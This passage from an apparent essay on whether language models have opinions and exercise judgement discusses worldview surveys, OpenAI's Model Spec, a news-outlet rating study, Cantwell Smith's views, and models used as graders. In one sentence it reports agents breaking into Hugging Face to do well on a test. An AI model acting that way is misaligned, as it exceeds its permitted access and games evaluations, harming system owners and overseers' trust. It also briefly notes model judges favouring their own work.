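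The format still forced a choice. The prompt for the first questionnaire told models to reply with exactly one of six phrases. Most complied, but Claude Haiku 4.5's behavior depended on the preceding conversation. It answered all 42 questions of the second questionnaire in fresh conversations and declined all 42 after a long dialogue with another copy of itself. In one reply it explained that it would not defend positions on deeply contested questions as though it had grounds for confidence. This differs from saying that an AI has no opinions. A person may also decline to give a view because she thinks she lacks good grounds for one, though she would be unlikely to have answered all the same questions earlier that day.

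*Worldviews in Large Language Models* uses "belief" much as interpretationists do. Survey answers alone can't show that the models have beliefs in this sense, and the paper leaves open whether the stated opinions guide what the models do elsewhere. If a model that calls the world unsafe also advises more travellers to stay at home, we can learn something about its advice from the survey.

### OpenAI's rules for contested questions

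Models answer questions about their opinions partly as their developers have trained them to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) commits the company not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. A chatbot that nudged millions of voters towards its own view could do all three.

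The advice about opinions is in a part of the Spec called "Seek the truth together". OpenAI's account of an earlier edition summarises this part as helping users to make their own best decisions. The model should avoid steering them with an agenda and should be objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists the rule "Assume an objective point of view", along with advice to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Users and developers can override most of the Spec's guidelines. If objectivity is one of the defaults they can override, a researcher who orders a model to pick a side may be overriding the rule that kept it from picking one, and her result will describe the model under that instruction.

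These rules restrict how a model behaves toward its users without implying that it has or lacks opinions. Similarly, a rule against campaigning at work can apply both to civil servants who have political views and to those who have none. A model can follow OpenAI's default by saying "people disagree about this, and here is why", which leaves open whether it has an opinion. If it says instead that it has no opinions, it makes a claim about itself that the rules don't require and that needs its own evidence.

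OpenAI also checks its models' replies for several faults, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article on a paper the company released in October 2025. These faults include acting as though the model had personal political opinions, amplifying a user's emotional political language, and covering only one side of a contested topic. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias". In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI published a wider set of tests of how well models follow the Spec, including how they handle sensitive topics.

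Measuring whether a model acts as though it has political opinions makes sense, because a reader can see this in its replies. But a reply that begins "I think taxes are too high" would count against the model whether it expressed a settled view or only copied a style from the training text. A new model with a better score voices fewer political opinions, but it may have just as many, and they may still affect which arguments it puts first.

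### Its own view, the text's view or the character's

Suppose a model writes that the city should spend more on buses. One could take this as the model's own opinion, as a report of views found in its training text, or as a statement that fits the character it is presenting.

If a model's answer is a report of its training text, it should change when that text changes. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) adapted models to particular news sources, such as radio shows or television broadcasts. The models' answers predicted survey responses about COVID-19 and consumer confidence among people who followed those sources, and the predictions were more accurate for people who followed them closely. We can treat such a model as a summary of what an audience has heard, without attributing to it a view of its own about the economy.

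This explanation fits less well after developers train a model further. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* used the first questionnaire to compare a version of Llama 3.1 70B fresh from pretraining with the finished chatbot made from it. The pretrained version's ratings of the world as good, safe and alive were within the human range, as expected of a summary of human writing. The finished version's ratings fell below that range. The paper suggests that a model that has learned to look for harm in users' requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous, although a single pair of models can't show this. If this is right, the finished model is not simply reporting what people write. The view would also be hard to call its designers' opinion, since it would be a side effect of training that nobody at Meta, which made Llama, had to believe or want.

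A direct test would be to ask a model, in separate conversations, what it thinks about buses and what most people who write about buses think. A model that always gave the same answer to both might only be reporting those writers' views. That explanation would be much less convincing if the answers regularly differed and the model described the writers' views accurately.

Researchers can test whether an opinion belongs to the character by changing only the character. A one-sentence instruction such as "You are a tax accountant" hardly changed the models' ratings of the world as good or safe, but it changed many answers on the second questionnaire. As tax accountants, the models favoured hierarchical authority more, and as philosophers, they were more inclined to think that reality is spiritual. Views that change with a one-sentence instruction are best described as the character's. The models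 did not always adopt the character they were given. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the role of an accountant who helps clients evade taxes in all 173 recorded attempts. Brockers and colleagues told Llama to write the thoughts of someone who strongly believed vaccinations were unnecessary. It complied on one occasion and then scored −1.98 on whether they are necessary, but on another it defended vaccines and scored 1.99. A view that persists despite an instruction to drop it is more likely to belong to the model's usual character than to a temporary role.

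Steady answers aren't enough to show that a model has an opinion of its own. The opinion should stay the same when "not" is added to the question. It should also appear unprompted, as when a councillor asks for help dividing next year's transport budget and the draft gives more to buses. And it should respond to reasons. If the councillor shows that most residents live far from any possible bus route, a model with an opinion about buses has a reason to reconsider it. Giving in to a user who merely repeats herself would suggest sycophancy, as it would on a factual question. A poll measures none of this, so it can rule out an opinion, as it does for Mixtral on free will, but it can't establish one.

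The three readings can be true together. The assistant character may get its views from the training text, and may be the only thing there that has any views. We distinguish an actor's opinions from her character's because she goes home after the play and says what she really thinks. If a model has no separate voice of this kind, and the assistant's views are stable and guide its work, then someone who says "that's only the persona's opinion" hasn't identified anyone else whose opinion would be the real one. The contrast still makes sense for a role a user has just invented, since the assistant had views before the role began and will probably return to them.

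### Opinions with a cause

Some people will object that none of this matters because training put the opinion there. In a clear example of such training, Brockers and colleagues collected Telegram messages about climate change, sorted them by opinion and trained five versions of Mixtral on 725 messages each. In discussion, each version drifted towards a stance that reflected its messages. The version trained on the strongest denial drifted towards the view that climate change is not important. No other model in the study did this, even when the researchers had assigned it that opinion.

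A person's opinion can be her own even when other people caused her to hold it. A woman may favour rent control because her parents were tenants who talked about it at dinner. If she had grown up in a landlord's family, she might well oppose it. We still call the opinion hers, and would even if her parents had set out to persuade her. We would hesitate if she repeated the slogan but voted for the other side, couldn't say what rent control is for, or kept the opinion after giving up everything that supported it. A press officer who defends her employer's policy all day also has an opinion that came from someone else, but she drops it when she leaves the office.

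The same questions apply to the Telegram models. If the version trained on climate denial also advised a farmer not to plan for drier summers, and could defend that advice, the opinion would be as much its own as any opinion such a system can have. If it only scored low on the one statement, the training would have changed only that reply. Planted facts such as the baking temperature differed in the same way depending on how they were planted, even though researchers had chosen all of them.

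The woman can move to another city, meet a few landlords and slowly change her mind, and the change stays with her. But a model's change of mind usually ends with the conversation, so the next user will get the opinion it had before. The instance in the councillor's conversation may have had a view and revised it, but thousands of other users still get the answer that the city should spend more on buses.

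## Whether a model that rates news outlets is judging them

A newspaper's reliability depends on facts, such as who owns the paper and whether it corrects its errors, and on how much those facts should count, so rating it requires judgement. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared how language models and people rate news outlets. They found that models often agree with expert raters, though they argued that the models reach their ratings by a different process, in which plausibility replaces verification. They measured the agreement, but whether the models were only simulating judgement also depends on what judgement is.

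### Six models and 2,286 homepages

The main expert ratings came from NewsGuard, which rates news sites on their editorial standards, transparency and accuracy. The researchers downloaded the homepages of English-language outlets and removed the code. They then asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, whether each outlet was reliable, without defining the word. All six rated 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard considered 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

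The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, where GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Both kinds of error matter, because a program that called every outlet unreliable would catch all the bad ones. A simple way to combine them is to average the two success rates. GPT-4o mini was right about 68% of the reliable outlets, so its average is at least:

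(85% + 68%) / 2 = 76.5%

GPT-4o mini's accuracy, averaged across reliable and unreliable outlets, is at most 82.5% if it was the model that recognised 97% of the unreliable ones. A program that always gave the same answer would average 50%.

Loru and colleagues also compared the models' ratings of 916 of the outlets with those from another organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check. The models were often more than 90% accurate on outlets with low or high credibility, but they disagreed about those in the middle. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable. It is hard to say this was wrong, because the experts used a middle category and the models had only two labels to choose from.

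Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. When asked for keywords to explain its ratings, each model tended to give words about transparency and neutrality for reliable outlets, and words such as "conspiracy", "trump", "biden" and "deep state" for unreliable ones. The researchers suggest that models confuse ordinary right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites because extremist language and misinformation often appear together in the training text. They don't think the models have partisan preferences. The keywords are only indirect evidence, because models sometimes misreport what influenced their choices.

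In another test, the models saw only an outlet's web address. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often a label is correct when a model gives it, and recall is how often a model gives the label to outlets that should have it. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 with the homepage to 0.78 without it, while GPT's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT seems to have relied mostly on what it had already learned about the outlets.

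### Fifty people in Rome

The researchers then asked fifty Italian speakers with no training in assessing news to choose five of six criteria and rank them. Each person looked at six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each and decided whether the site was reliable. A group of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The comparison covered 27 outlets.

Both the people and the model put factual accuracy first. The model usually placed ownership transparency in its top three, while people rarely chose it, and those who did often ranked it last. People gave more weight to professional writing and to whether a site used emotional or manipulative language.

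The people's ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The agents identified all the unreliable outlets but had trouble with the reliable ones, and rejected 77% of the outlets that people trusted. These figures are rough because they come from so few outlets and only one model. It is still striking that the model favoured a criterion that professional fact-checkers use. Loru and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that people often rely on surface cues and intuition.

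Walter Quattrociocchi, the study's senior author, writes in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that people considered external facts, earlier events and their own experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. The published comparison doesn't show this difference. It records how people ranked the six criteria, and two of the criteria they favoured concern how a site is written.

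### The definition behind the verdict

Loru and colleagues contrast pattern-based approximation with "normative reasoning", by which they mean applying explicit quality standards and reasoning about the context. Two months later, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gave a fuller definition of human judgement as a "world-directed, value-infused commitment" that combines an understanding of causes with emotion, identity and moral purpose.

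If that is what judgement requires, the news ratings can't show whether models judge. A model without emotions or an identity would not be judging, even if it agreed with NewsGuard about every outlet and gave the same reasons. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept this consequence. They use "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, and say that it persists even when a system's answers are accurate.

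Their case rests instead on seven contrasts between people and models, in grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. Some of these can be tested. They claim, for example, that models have no metacognition at all, so that "I'm not sure" never reflects an internal signal, and that a model can't withhold judgement. But Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes declined to give its views, and the strongest models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. These results make such a sweeping claim hard to defend, though they don't show that models monitor themselves as people do.

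The news data are more relevant to the narrower definition, which requires applying standards in context. People and the model both ranked factual accuracy first, but Loru and colleagues think this probably reflects deliberation in people and word associations in models. They infer the word associations from indirect evidence such as the keywords, and they did not test people in the same way. For a fair comparison, they would also need to show people only an outlet's name. Many readers could rate a newspaper they know without opening it, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't judge newspapers.

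The study's abstract says that models "may rely" on word associations and statistical patterns, but its conclusion says that they do. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* cites the cautious wording, then adds that the finding suggests apparent reasoning is surface-level pattern matching.

### Sorting outlets for relevant reasons

If judging news outlets just means sorting them well for reasons that bear on their reliability, then the models did a fair amount of judging. They sorted the English-language outlets much better than chance. An outlet's ownership is a relevant reason, and its reputation can be one too. For example, a librarian who remembers that a paper printed invented interviews last year can warn a student about it without looking at today's homepage.

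An outlet's politics is not a relevant reason, so the extra errors about right-leaning outlets count against the models. But on this definition, those errors show that the models judged with a bias, as people often do, rather than that they failed to judge.

Existing outlets differ in many ways, so a better test would change one feature at a time. Researchers could replace the politicians and slogans on a homepage while leaving its sources, corrections and ownership notice alone. If the rating changed, the model was responding to politics. They could then leave the politics alone and remove the corrections. If the model's ratings depended on the corrections, it would be sorting outlets for a relevant reason.

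This definition may be too broad, since a sieve sorts gravel by size and nobody thinks it judges the stones. Unlike a sieve, a human rater can take new kinds of information into account. If she learns that a site's owner also runs the company it praises in every issue, she can lower her rating even if ownership has never affected her ratings before. Requiring a model to do the same would exclude the sieve without requiring emotions or an identity.

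### Reckoning and judgement

The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith gave the fullest argument for reserving the word "judgement" in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In an abstract for a talk, he distinguished reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, from judgement, which is dispassionate thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but thought that nothing in AI approached judgement.

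*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes Smith's example of a user who tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer obeys, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to that one. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish the user's stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive". Someone with judgement knows that her picture of a situation may be wrong and corrects it when it doesn't match the world, which Smith calls deferring to the world.

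In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Smith's requirement that the difference between right and wrong must also matter to the system itself. Smith wrote that computers "don't give a damn", even though they represent the world in ways that matter to us.

His argument fits the news study well. If a fraudster copied a respected newspaper's homepage, a model that received only the text would give the fake site the same rating as the original. A journalist who had recommended the fake site would be embarrassed to learn it was fraudulent and would try to warn her readers.

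### Evidence that would count against Smith

An agent that could look up who had registered the web address might discover the copy and withdraw its rating. It would then be distinguishing the outlet from the text in front of it, and correcting its earlier view based on what it found. Similarly, in the USB example, a program can check the stick's serial number. Smith could reply that "the stick with this number" is only another description. But people also recognise their belongings by features such as a scratch or a colour, and a good enough copy would fool them too. The important difference is that a person who learns of the swap understands what went wrong and looks for her own stick. Researchers could tell an agent about the swap and see whether it did the same and tried to remove her file from the trickster's stick.

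Evidence that a model cares about the truth is harder to get. One sign would be an agent that kept checking an outlet's claims without being asked, and reported the truth even when a false rating would have scored higher. The agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to do well in a test did not show this kind of commitment.

Colangelo and Galli (2026), in *The sophist in the server*, describe another reason for doubt. A model gave them a fluent explanation of a biological puzzle, then argued the opposite just as readily and confidently when asked. This looks like a lack of commitment, though debaters and lawyers also argue either side on request. A more informative test would be to ask the model for its own verdict after it had written both arguments, and to vary their order. If its verdict always matched the argument it wrote last, it wouldn't be committed to either.

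A defender of Smith might say that no behaviour of this kind could show that anything matters to a machine. The requirement would then resemble the view that only conscious beings have beliefs, and better ratings would not be evidence that a model meets the requirement.

### People who rate things without much care

Much routine human judging would also fail Smith's test. The participants in Rome had a time limit for each site and nothing to lose by being wrong. An insurance clerk approving her fortieth claim for a broken phone that afternoon may not care much whether it is genuine. We would still say she judged it valid, though perhaps carelessly. Smith partly anticipates this objection. Mitchell quotes him as calling judgement the standard to which human thinking "should aspire".

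Smith's defender can add that the clerk, unlike a reckoning system, is able to care, and would do so if a claim involved someone's home. That is a real difference, but "she judged the claim valid" reports what she did, not what she could do. English uses "judgement" for both the ability and the act. Saying that someone has judgement praises her good sense, but a person with little sense still makes judgements. Smith explains that he is using the word for what someone is missing when we say she lacks judgement. His argument is therefore a better reason to deny that a model has judgement than to deny that it judged an outlet unreliable.

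In some professions, judgement also involves being answerable for the result. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* treats the legitimacy of clinical judgement as depending partly on who makes it and on their commitment to accept responsibility. Even if a hospital considers a model's recommendation excellent, it still needs someone to answer for the treatment.

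### Models that grade other models

Artificial intelligence researchers use the word "judge" in a more modest sense. They often have one model grade another's answers, and call the grader an "LLM-as-a-judge". In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two experts and several models rated an agent's answers to 30 questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers compared each model's ratings with the experts' average and chose GPT-4.1 as their main judge because its ratings agreed well with that average.

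Some judge models grade a model's reasons as well as its answers. In *Solver to System* (2026), models had to say whether programs for solving equations were valid. Because a model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, a judge model also examined the explanations. A human expert who couldn't see the judge's marks then checked 20 cases in which the verdict was right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge found incorrect claims in six of ten explanations, and the expert found them in four.

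"Judge" in these papers is the name of a role in an experiment. A model is literally a judge in this technical sense if the researchers use its marks, even if it gives the highest mark to the longest answer. The name therefore doesn't show that the model weighs anything, and McDermott might have preferred a neutral one such as G0034. Psychologists use "judgment" in a similarly undemanding way for the ratings they collect. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* applies the word to models. It treats as uncontroversial the claim that they could make reliable judgments about a word's part of speech, but finds it less clear that anyone should rely on them for moral judgments.

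A model with this job may also be judging in the ordinary sense, and the known faults of model judges suggest a way to test this. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) lists findings that the order and length of answers influence model judges, which also tend to favour their own work. Researchers can swap two answers or pad one with empty sentences. If the marks change, the judge is responding to something irrelevant, as models did when they marked down news outlets for their politics.

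*Semantic Laundering* argues that these biases are symptoms of a deeper problem, which is that using one model's output to justify another's is circular, however much the grader improves. But teachers also use human judgement to assess the judgement in their pupils' essays, and their marking is circular only if nothing outside it can show that the marks are wrong. *Solver to System* had outside checks, because the programs in the audited cases were known to be corrupted and the expert independently assessed the explanations.

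In a court, "judge" has a stricter meaning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how three models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. On the written judgment, GPT-4.1 scored 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. Members of the exam committee also said that models lack the empathy and ethical responsibility that legal decisions require. A newer model might pass the exam, but passing wouldn't resolve the objection about responsibility. Even a human candidate with full marks must be given the authority to decide appeals.
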